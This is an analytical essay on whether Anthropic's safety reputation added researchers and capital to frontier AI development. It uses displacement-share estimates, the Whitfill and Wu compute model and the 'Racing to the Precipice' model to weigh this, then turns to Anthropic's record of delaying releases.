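Before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had to publish a prospectus describing its business and its risks. The company used safety partly as a selling point. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a letter in which the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization" and say they started it largely to help the world gain the benefits of AI and avoid its dangers.

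Anthropic also asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms", according to Dina. The request might attract investors who share the founders' concerns. It also protects the company, because shareholders who have read it will find it harder to complain later that Anthropic gave up profit.

Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. He notes that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it told investors it would lose to its rivals otherwise. It also made clear that it would not slow down on its own. If he is right, Anthropic and its bankers thought that talk of expensive precautions would put off more investors than it attracted. Both had good reason to study what investors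 wanted, so their judgement is some evidence of it.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, was struck by how much the company did admit. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might be unable to cover the damage from a disaster. These readings are compatible, because a company can describe a danger frankly and still say little about what it would give up to prevent it.

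#### Safety as a risk to the business

Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some of those risks come from Anthropic's own safety positions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company expects more criticism from powerful politicians because of its values, lobbying and executives' statements. It told investors that it could face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble getting visas for its staff. It still intends to keep speaking out about AI policy.

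A company's lawyers list unlikely risks as well as likely ones to protect it from shareholder lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how much Anthropic's safety positions will cost it.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence because the company has already lost a customer over it. Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

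Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, the dispute could seriously damage Anthropic's reputation however it ends. Other customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic showed its caution by refusing the Pentagon's terms despite the harm to itself, and people who worry about AI may have trusted it more as a result. But the refusal also caused legal trouble, which an investor might have chosen a careful developer to avoid.

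Despite the risks, Anthropic sold its shares above its suggested price range. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, according to a *Financial Times* report that Dina cites, but the final figure was about $1.5 trillion. AI shares had fallen generally that autumn, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from politics.

### OpenAI and SpaceX raised similar sums

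OpenAI has raised money on a similar scale with a much weaker reputation for caution, particularly since Jan Leike and other safety researchers left in 2024. *Anthropic Secures $30 Billion in Historic Funding Round* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $40 billion in one round in 2025. Anthropic's Series E and Series F that year totaled $16.5 billion.

Anthropic then caught up with OpenAI. Its Series H valued it at $965 billion, just above OpenAI's most recent valuation at the time, $852 billion, as The State of AI noted. By November 2026, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

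PitchBook's analysis makes it less likely that Anthropic's higher valuation is a reward for safety. In June, PitchBook scored the quality of each company's business out of ten, giving Anthropic 8.2 and OpenAI 4.8. Investors were paying $117.7 billion per point for Anthropic and $177.5 billion per point for OpenAI. If the scores are fair, Anthropic was cheaper for the quality of its business, whereas one would expect it to be more expensive if investors were paying extra for caution. However, PitchBook devised the scores itself, and a different method might reverse the result.

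SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion from the public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion, despite xAI's weak reputation for caution. Investors were also buying a rocket business, so the comparison with Anthropic is loose. Still, a frontier developer evidently does not need a reputation for safety to raise tens of billions of dollars once it has products that sell or a profitable parent company.

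These comparisons are less informative about 2021, when Anthropic had nothing to sell. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI shows that a commercial investor was willing to back an AI laboratory before ChatGPT existed. But OpenAI also had a public-spirited reputation then, so this doesn't show how much a laboratory could have raised without one.

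## Would these people and this money otherwise have gone to less careful developers?

OpenAI and SpaceX raised as much money as Anthropic without much of a reputation for caution, so they might have raised even more, and hired many of Anthropic's staff, if Anthropic had never existed. The displacement share, d, is the fraction of a careful developer's researchers and money that would otherwise have gone to less careful frontier developers. If a careful developer attracts R researchers, it draws dR of them away from those developers and adds the other (1 − d)R to the frontier.

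| d | Moved from rivals, out of 1,000 recruits | Added to the frontier | Added if rivals replace half of those they lose with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 700 | 850 |
| 0.6 | 600 | 400 | 700 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 550 |

The last column matters because a rival that loses a researcher usually wants to replace her. If it finds the replacement at a university, one more person works on frontier AI, even though the original recruit only changed employers. How often this happens depends on what limits the rival's hiring. A rival with plenty of money and few good applicants would have hired the university researcher anyway, so losing someone doesn't cause it to hire anyone extra. A rival with a fixed number of jobs and a long queue of applicants will fill the vacancy with the next person.

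Money can have the opposite effect on the total. Without the careful developer, its investors might have funded rivals, which might have used the money to hire people from outside frontier development. In that case, the 1,000 recruits add fewer people than the table shows. The displacement share for money therefore affects the number of researchers as well as the number of chips.

Anthropic's commitment to safety seems to have attracted some of the engineers who left OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Fortune (2025). But a person's last employer is an imperfect guide to where they would otherwise have gone. Jan Leike had already resigned from OpenAI when he joined Anthropic, and he might instead have returned to DeepMind, where he once worked, or gone to a non-profit. A doctoral student whom Anthropic hires from a university may also have had an offer from OpenAI, so she might have entered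 frontier development anyway.

People who chose Anthropic because of safety are probably less likely than its staff as a whole to have otherwise joined another frontier developer. An engineer who came for the shares would have found OpenAI's attractive too, but one who came because she trusted Anthropic has a reason to avoid OpenAI. An estimate based on all Anthropic staff will therefore tend to understate how many of the people drawn by its safety reputation would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI.

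### Karnofsky's argument that others would fill the gap

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest case that withdrawing from AI companies would achieve little. He co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, before he joined Anthropic. Fortune reported in February 2025 that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and other safety planning under Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders. He has a large financial stake in the company through his marriage to Daniela Amodei, and in his 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin he called himself "not exactly a neutral party".

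Many people who worry about AI see its development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would prefer to slow down together but each keeps going only because the others do. Anyone who joins them makes the problem worse, much as each person who drops litter does. Karnofsky accepts this reasoning about litter but thinks AI is different because too many of the people involved do not want to slow down. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may be willing to accept a chance of destroying the world for a chance at the most successful business in history. He expects these people would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out, because they would be more likely to win and would find it easier to hire people who want to work at the frontier.

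Karnofsky then considered a much larger withdrawal, in which everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and would like it to develop more slowly refused to have anything to do with AI companies or capabilities work. He predicted "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down". The remaining developers would take all the investment and a lot of the talent.

So Karnofsky expects that all of the money but only some of the people would go to another developer. For money, that implies a displacement share close to 1. He said the main effect would be to lose people who do capabilities work because they care about safety, and that AI would move more slowly without them. This concedes part of the critics' case, and it is more believable than the rest of the argument because he has a financial interest in the opposite conclusion.

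Karnofsky would prefer slower AI development, all else equal, but he thinks a careful developer would do more harm than good by withdrawing from the frontier. A developer that stays competitive can find safety measures cheap enough for others to copy, and it can study the most capable models and report publicly on how they behave. It can also put pressure on rivals by recruiting people who want a responsible employer.

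Karnofsky did not put a number on "slight", and the word could cover losses different enough to matter a good deal to the critics. Suppose a fifth of all capabilities researchers share his worries and leave. If rivals could replace 90% of their work, the frontier would lose 2% of its research effort. If rivals could replace only 40%, it would lose 12%.

His argument also fits 2025 better than 2021. By 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI were all spending heavily and competing for the same researchers. When Anthropic started in 2021, ChatGPT did not exist, and far fewer investors were looking for an AI laboratory to back. A safety-minded researcher or investor who stayed away then would have been harder to replace.

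Some defenders go further than Karnofsky and describe Anthropic as a middleman. They argue that investors want to fund AI research and researchers want to be paid to do it, so without Anthropic the same money would have reached the same people through OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In effect, they claim that d is 1 for everybody. That is plausible for researchers who don't much mind where they work, but wrong for any who would refuse to work for the alternatives.

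### Capabilities researchers who would refuse to work for OpenAI

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of people who do capabilities work there would not do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He says they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. Samin disagrees and wants them to stop, because he believes Anthropic's part in the race makes a catastrophe more likely and would bring it sooner. He did not say who these people are or how he arrived at the number.

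Samin and Karnofsky agree that such people exist but disagree about how much difference they make, which depends partly on when they joined. Three dozen people would have been 42% of Anthropic's 85 staff at the start of 2023, but they are less than 1% of its roughly 5,300 staff now. Samin was writing in 2025, when the company's size was between the two. Early staff also tend to matter more than later ones because they build the systems and teams that others join.

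A researcher who says she would never work for OpenAI loses little by refusing, because she can work at Anthropic instead. Without Anthropic, she would have had to choose between OpenAI and giving up some of the most interesting work in her field. Many people with the same worries did work at OpenAI before 2021. Anthropic's founders are the clearest example. Two of them, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, did some of OpenAI's most important capabilities research. If nobody had funded Anthropic, several of the founders might have stayed and continued that research.

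Samin's claim is about capabilities work, though, and a researcher who does that work at a more careful developer might have agreed to do only safety work at OpenAI. She would be counted as displaced in a tally of people, since she would have been at a frontier developer either way, but her capabilities work would still be new. So d can be high for people and noticeably lower for the work that speeds up AI.

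### Non-profits, universities and government

Someone who turns down every frontier developer can still work on AI safety. Paul Christiano, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. If Anthropic mainly attracts people who would otherwise have made similar choices, then d is low, and Anthropic is drawing people out of independent research into frontier development.

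There are now a fair number of such jobs. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, up from 300 in 2022, and that another 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. Only 90 of the technical researchers in its count worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. The UK government's AI Security Institute had 50, the evaluator METR had 31, and most of the others worked in small non-profits, start-ups and university groups.

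A researcher looking for a job in 2022 had much less choice. There were only about 300 technical safety jobs in the world, including those at the big developers, so she might easily have found nothing suitable elsewhere. Pay was another obstacle, because universities, governments and non-profits can rarely match what AI companies offer and have always had to recruit partly on the value of the work. An AI company with a reputation for safety can offer both high pay and a worthwhile cause, so it competes with these employers more directly than a company like Meta does.

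In late 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technology companies and senior engineers to apply for research residencies of six weeks to six months. It offered pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year and required no background in machine learning. It aims for every resident to be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. Few physics professors who have never trained a model would otherwise have joined OpenAI, so d must be close to zero for this group. But the residents work on safety, and some will presumably go on to non-profits, so they may add more to safety research than to the speed of frontier development.

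For experienced safety researchers, the best evidence is a list by METR founder Beth Barnes of 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on AI safety before they joined. She expected to be wrong about roughly two of them. Twenty-one had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine had worked on safety full-time at universities or non-profits. If each person's alternative was to return to the same kind of employer, d would be 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7.

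The true figure could be higher or lower. Barnes wrote the list from memory to show that Anthropic had taken far more experienced people out of the field than METR had, not to draw a fair sample. It includes three of Anthropic's founders, who started the company rather than joining it. Someone who had lost faith in OpenAI's safety work might otherwise have left for a non-profit, which would lower d, while someone who had just finished a doctorate on AI safety might have joined DeepMind's safety team, which would raise it.

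#### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, the non-profit that interviewed Karnofsky, advises people on how to do good with their careers, and many who worry about AI read it. Its recommendation in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* is "it's complicated". It believes that a job at one of these companies is the most useful thing some readers could do. But it warns that some of the jobs may be extremely harmful, and tells readers to be willing to leave if they conclude that theirs is.

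80,000 Hours published the article in June 2023 and revised it in May 2024 to give more cautious advice, after events that year had made the organization more concerned about working for frontier developers (Koehler, 2024). Koehler also thinks the vast majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up AI, including many outside research and engineering.

Someone who follows this advice compares a job at Anthropic with jobs outside frontier AI development as well as with jobs at OpenAI. If she is close to staying out of frontier development, one company she regards as careful could change her mind. The displacement share is therefore likely to be lower among readers of 80,000 Hours than among engineers who never thought of leaving the industry. Nobody has published figures on how many of those readers joined Anthropic, or what they turned down.

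### How many safety researchers work at Anthropic?

A participant in an online discussion estimated that Anthropic employs about 55% of the AI safety researchers connected with effective altruism, giving more weight to those the participant considered more talented. The participant had kept spreadsheets of the field for several years and checked the figure with other people. The estimate is widely repeated as a claim that Anthropic employs more than half of the people working on AI safety. Another participant doubted it, particularly if the count includes people who do non-technical work.

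Other counts give much lower figures. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put only 40 of its 604 technical researchers, or 7%, at Anthropic. Its author used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and acknowledged that the figures for the big companies might be too low. The count excludes staff who spend only part of their time on safety.

*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gives a rough estimate of 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of a combined workforce of more than 11,000, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

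We can check the 55% against these two counts. Subtracting the 90 company researchers from the 604 leaves 514 people outside the big developers, and adding Olson's 373 gives 887. Even if all of the 170 worked at Anthropic and none at Google DeepMind, Anthropic's share would be 19%. That is a rough ceiling because the two counts come from different years and use different definitions, but Anthropic's share of everyone who works on AI safety is clearly below 55%. The 55% figure could still be right for the most experienced researchers, or for people with close ties to effective altruism.

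Those are also the people non-profits and governments most want to hire. A participant in the discussion with Barnes thought that Anthropic had greatly reduced the supply of experienced researchers available to everyone else, and that Google DeepMind had reduced it less. But technical safety work as a whole doubled between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic may have hired many of the field's senior people without stopping the field from attracting junior ones.

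### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes one such decision in detail. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying whether AI might take power from people. He left for Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He believed at the time that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

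Carlsmith thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked. A frontier developer can do some useful things that outsiders cannot, such as studying the most capable models for signs of danger and sharing what it finds. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its role in speeding up AI and intensifying the race. He also felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic.

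He added that the thought experiment should include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would all be at OpenAI, a world without Anthropic has about as many people at the frontier and one fewer developer that cares about safety. That world looks considerably better if many of the staff would be working for governments or independent evaluators. Carlsmith's judgement therefore depends on d, which he did not estimate.

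Carlsmith also worried that Anthropic already had too much of the AI safety community's talent. People who work together may come to think alike, and may hesitate to criticise an employer where so many of their friends work. If Anthropic makes a serious mistake, a large part of the field will be involved in it. Some of its researchers would also be more useful elsewhere. Carlsmith thought these concerns were real but joined anyway, because he believed that his particular job was more valuable at Anthropic than at other organisations.

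Carlsmith almost certainly belongs to the (1 − d)R, the additions to the frontier. He came from a philanthropic funder, and he wrote that he felt more comfortable working for Anthropic than for some of its competitors because of its attitude to safety. But he does little capabilities work, though his work on Claude's character may contribute indirectly if it makes Claude sell better.

Carlsmith agreed with Karnofsky about the prisoner's dilemma, concluding that some developers would race ahead whatever the others did. They worked together at Open Philanthropy for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Carlsmith has also said that he plans to accept shares in Anthropic for now, partly because he could give the money away. He acknowledges that the shares could bias him.

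### What the early investors would have funded instead

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, has said that he invested in AI companies hoping to influence how seriously they took the risks. In 2023 he told the news site Semafor that it was great to have a developer focused on safety, but that starting another developer was also proliferation.

An investor who wants influence might also back a careless developer, since influence would do the most good there. Tallinn's motive therefore makes it a little more likely that he would otherwise have invested in another AI company. But his opportunities were limited, because Google already owned DeepMind and Microsoft was backing OpenAI. Tallinn also gives large sums to research on AI risk, so it is at least as likely that he would have spent the money on grants.

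Much the same applies to Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Their main alternative to funding Anthropic was probably to make more grants to non-profits and universities, where the money would have done little to speed up frontier AI development.

FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic is the largest part of the early money. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried was also funding the FTX Future Fund, a charitable programme that gave grants for reducing risks from AI and pandemics. His companies were buying stakes in hundreds of businesses, most of them in cryptocurrency, and put more than $1 billion into a single bitcoin-mining company. If he had not invested in Anthropic, the money would probably have gone into more grants, more cryptocurrency or covering the shortfall in FTX's accounts. Very little of it was likely to reach OpenAI or Google.

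### Investors who own shares in both

Many of Anthropic's later investors have also funded OpenAI. They include Altimeter, Dragoneer and Sequoia, three of the main investors in Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026. Microsoft and Nvidia have also invested in both companies.

These investors did not have to choose between the two developers, which suggests that the total amount invested in AI is not fixed. An investor with a fixed amount to put into AI would have had to invest a dollar less in OpenAI for each dollar she invested in Anthropic, so d would be 1. In practice, a firm that sees two promising developers can invest in both by selling other assets or raising a new fund.

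Suppose a fund has invested $6 billion in OpenAI and $4 billion in Anthropic. If Anthropic had not existed, the fund might have put $2 billion of the $4 billion into OpenAI and the rest into chip makers, software companies and government bonds. Its displacement share would be 0.5. A fund that already owned as much of OpenAI as its rules allowed could not have bought more, so its displacement share would depend on whether it would have invested in xAI or Google.

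OpenAI would also have had to accept the extra money. By November 2026, investors wanted far more shares than Anthropic was offering, so the company could decide how much to raise. OpenAI was probably in a similar position. If more investors had wanted its shares, it could have sold the same number at a higher price, or raised the same sum by giving up less of the company, so only part of the extra demand would have become extra spending on AI.

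Some evidence points the other way. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had asked its investors not to back five rivals, including Anthropic. OpenAI evidently thought that money for a competitor could hurt it, although it may have been more worried about investors passing on confidential information. Many firms now own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the request did not work for long.

### Why ethical investors matter more at the start

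Some of Anthropic's shareholders may have bought its shares because they approve of the company, and would not own OpenAI's. Once a company's shares trade on a public market, such people have little effect on its cost of capital, which is the return it has to offer investors. When ethical investors refuse to own a company's shares, other people buy them and want only a slightly higher return for doing so. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen, two finance professors, found the difference too small to change what companies invest in.

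A simplified model shows why. Suppose ethical investors have a fraction λ of all the money in the stock market, and they avoid companies that make up a fraction x of its value. Let m be the extra return that people expect from shares compared with safe assets, and ρ the correlation between the avoided shares and the rest. If all the shares are about equally risky, the avoided companies' cost of capital rises by roughly

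m × x × λ/(1 − λ) × (1 − ρ²).

In the formula, λ/(1 − λ) measures how much more of the avoided shares the other investors have to hold than they would like. They mind little if those shares are a small part of the market, which makes x low. They mind even less if the avoided shares rise and fall with everything else they own, which makes 1 − ρ² small. They can then sell some of their other shares to make room without changing their overall risk much.

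If m is 6%, x is 2%, λ is 10% and ρ is 0.8, the cost of capital rises by 0.0048 percentage points. A developer that raised $10 billion would have to offer investors about $480,000 more a year, which is less than it pays many of its researchers.

Anthropic's early funding rounds were very different from the market the model assumes, in which many investors can each buy a small amount and sell it whenever they like. In 2021 Anthropic depended on a handful of people, who had to commit millions of dollars to a company with no product and could not easily sell their shares. Suppose 80% of the money available to such a company belonged to people who would fund only a careful developer. If Anthropic had not seemed careful, λ/(1 − λ) would have been 4 instead of 0.11, and the remaining investors would have wanted a premium 36 times larger. They would also have had to put much more of their own wealth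 into a single risky company, and might have refused at any price.

### Estimates for each group

Nobody has measured d for any of these groups, so the ranges below are judgements. The last column gives the additions per 1,000 people or $1 billion, not counting anyone rivals hire as replacements.

| Group | Estimated d | Added to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 0.4 to 0.7 | 300 to 600 people |
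| Capabilities engineers | 0.7 to 0.95 | 50 to 300 people |
| Early money, 2021–2022 | 0 to 0.3 | $700 million to $1 billion |
| Late money, from 2023 | 0.5 to 0.85 | $150 million to $500 million |

For safety researchers, the top of the range is 0.7, the figure Barnes's list implies. The true value is probably lower, because some of the people who had left OpenAI were unlikely to join a similar company, and because Anthropic also recruits professors and other newcomers. It is unlikely to be much below 0.4, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams and can pay far more than a university.

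Most capabilities engineers had good offers from several frontier developers and, judging by their public statements, seldom moved because of safety. The dozens of people Samin mentions are the main reason to set d below 1. Among engineers who joined Anthropic in its first two years, d could have been well below 0.7, because three dozen such people would have been a large part of the company then.

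The range for early money is low because the most likely alternatives were grants and cryptocurrency. It would be higher if Tallinn or Bankman-Fried had been determined to own part of an AI company and had found another one willing to sell. The range for late money is the least certain of the four because it depends on how much more OpenAI, Google and xAI would have chosen to spend, which the companies themselves may not know.

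These ranges imply that $490 million to $700 million of the early money Anthropic raised was new to frontier development. Anthropic has raised about $258 billion since then, of which nearly $39 billion would be new at the highest displacement share in the table and $129 billion at the lowest. But most of the late investors came for Anthropic's revenue, so its safety reputation is responsible for their money mainly to the extent that the company could not have started without that reputation.

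## How much faster does AI advance because of it?

If Anthropic has hired 2,000 engineers for capabilities work, and a fifth of them would otherwise have stayed out of frontier development, it has added 400 people to the frontier. That could make powerful AI arrive days or months sooner, depending on what limits the research. A clever recruit helps a developer that is short of ideas much more than one that already has more ideas than chips to test them on.

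### Can researchers make up for scarce chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model how quickly a developer improves its algorithms, the methods that turn data and computing power into a capable AI model. For improvements of a given difficulty, the speed is proportional to

F(K, L)^λ.

K is the computing power available for research, L is the researchers' labour, and F combines them into a single amount of research effort. The exponent λ is 1 if no researchers duplicate each other's work, and lower if some do.

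How F combines researchers and chips depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a developer can replace one with the other. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce chips, for example by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits how much more of the other can help. At σ = 0, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra chips.

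Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that decade, so they checked how far the companies had shifted from people to chips. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that people and chips are good substitutes.

They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing power became cheaper. They estimated σ at −0.10 in this version. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value near zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are almost useless without each other.

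The same 27 yearly observations therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu included people who do no research in their staff numbers. They also assumed that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. They recommend caution about both results.

The value of σ matters much less when a developer adds a few researchers than when it adds many. If a developer splits its research budget equally between people and chips, and λ = 1, doubling its researchers without buying more chips raises its research effort by 47% when σ is 2.58 but by only 8% when σ is 0.1. Adding 4% more researchers raises it by 2.0% and 1.8% respectively, and such a small addition would have no effect only if σ were almost exactly zero.

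For small additions, the share of the research budget that goes to people matters more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 70%, the share for all American research and development. Frontier developers buy far more chips than a typical research organisation, so they probably spend a smaller share on people.

### From 400 researchers to five weeks

Suppose 10,000 people already work on frontier capabilities and the rate of progress rises with the square root of their labour. Adding 400 recruits gives 4% more labour, and the square root of 1.04 is about 1.02, so AI advances about 2% faster. Five years of progress would then take about 255 weeks instead of 260.

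| Assumptions | Faster progress | Weeks saved over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% more labour, square root | 2.0% | 5 |
| Each recruit does the work of three average researchers | 5.8% | 14 |
| People matter more (exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5) | 2.8% | 7 |
| Computing power is the bottleneck (exponent of 0.1) | 0.4% | 1 |
| 4% more labour and 4% more computing power, λ = 1 | 4.0% | 10 |
| As in the top row, but total research effort doubles every year | 2.0% | 1.4 |

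How much recruits speed up AI development depends heavily on how good they are. A company that can choose among many applicants will hire better-than-average people, and some of the researchers who joined Anthropic early had led the work on GPT-3. If a few dozen people contribute as much as hundreds of others, the number of recruits is a poor measure of what they add.

The bottom row may be the most realistic. If research effort doubles every year even without the recruits, most of the progress in any five-year period happens near the end, so a 2% boost puts the industry only about ten days ahead of where it would have been. Even that requires the recruits to remain 4% of a growing workforce.

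If the frontier includes all 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers in Zeki Data's count, 400 recruits add just under 2% to its labour, which halves the five weeks. Recruits may also stop doing capabilities work. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others in November.

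Money speeds up progress by paying for more staff or more computing power, but the extra computing power depends on someone making more chips. When chip factories are at full capacity, a developer with more money outbids its rivals for the same chips, and frontier developers as a group get no more than before. Over several years, chip makers respond to higher prices by building factories, and more of the money turns into computing power. Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised when it filed its prospectus, so much of the effect of its recent funding is yet to come.

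Other shortages could limit progress too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) discusses several, including a lack of good training data. More staff or money would help less if data were the main obstacle, although some of the new researchers might find ways to get more out of existing data.

### How rivals respond

The calculation above leaves out how OpenAI and Google react to a strong competitor. If Anthropic's success leads its rivals to employ 10% more researchers and buy 10% more computing power, and λ is 1, the frontier could move almost 10% faster. That would save nearly 24 weeks over five years, almost five times the direct effect of the 400 recruits.

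Nobody has measured this reaction, and it could be much smaller. Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, which leaves OpenAI with less revenue to spend on research. Google would have had good reason to compete with OpenAI even without Anthropic. A fourth or fifth strong developer probably changes its rivals' plans less than the second one did.

Rivals can also release their models sooner without making them any better. A company that cuts three months of testing releases the same model three months earlier, which gives society less time to prepare for it. Apart from bringing in revenue and lessons sooner, the earlier release does little to speed up the next model.

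### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which developers can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

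Assume that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The reduction also makes its AI more dangerous, but the team suffers from that only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(e × n),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

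With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, three teams each choose a safety level of 0.67, so the risk of disaster is 33%. If a fourth team joins, each team chooses 0.5, and the risk rises to 50%. Each team now has a smaller chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about how dangerous its own AI would be.

The number of teams also matters when everyone can see how capable the others are. The leader's precautions are then limited by the size of its lead, because if it took any more, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own and overtake. The leader's maximum safety level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead, capped at 1 (full safety). With e = 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.6, while a lead of 0.1 reduces that to 0.2. More teams tend to mean smaller leads, so the risk goes up again. Frontier developers are closest to this case, because they can test each other's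 products. In a passage Constantin quotes, Amodei describes the American developers as "rarely more than a few months apart".

More competitors can also reduce the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not the others', only weak teams take big risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula with e = 0.5, adding a fourth team raises the risk from 62.5% to 68% when μ = 1. When μ = 6, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, adding a fourth team lowers the risk from 0.9% to 0.6%.

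The model supports part of the case against Anthropic. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and they think dividing a team would help only in very specific situations. The group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic divided a team. But the teams in the model differ only in capability, and all dislike losing to the same degree. Anthropic's defenders say it cares more about avoiding a disaster than its rivals do, and the model includes no team like that. The model also doesn't include time, so it can show why an extra competitor might make everyone less careful, but not how much sooner anyone would finish.

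### What did holding back Claude achieve?

Anthropic's best evidence of restraint dates from 2022. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude that spring and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* (*Time*, 2024) that Amodei knew a release could bring the company fame and fortune. Singh's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that some employees feared a release would lead other companies to rush out their own chatbots.

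In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei put the delay at "roughly six months". He said Anthropic had been unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted to start a race. He also thought the delay had done real commercial harm. In an interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he said the worry was about an "arms race".

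OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and the race began anyway. If releasing Claude that summer would have had the same effect, Anthropic's decision to hold it back delayed the race by three to six months. That is several times the five weeks in the illustration above, and Anthropic gave up a great deal for that delay.

However, those months do not offset the acceleration that critics complain about. Without Anthropic, there would have been no Claude to release in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT would presumably still have started the race in November. By waiting, Anthropic avoided speeding up AI development, but it did not slow it down compared with a world without the company. The same is true of its practice of not publishing most of its capabilities work, which the 2023 document describes.

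Anthropic has shown restraint since then. In *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei lists nine decisions that he says cost the company money but made AI safer. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, but only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had better safeguards against cyberattacks and released them generally. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

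Delaying training is stronger evidence of restraint than delaying a release. Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

A six-week wait by one developer is about as long as the time the 400 recruits saved over five years, but it does not cancel out that speedup. The other developers keep working, and if they are only a few months behind, one of them may take the lead. The frontier slows by much less than six weeks unless they wait too.

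### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that it had set new industry benchmarks. The largest version, Opus, beat rival models on most of the usual tests. This surprised some people who followed the company closely, because they had understood that Anthropic would not release a model more capable than its rivals' models.

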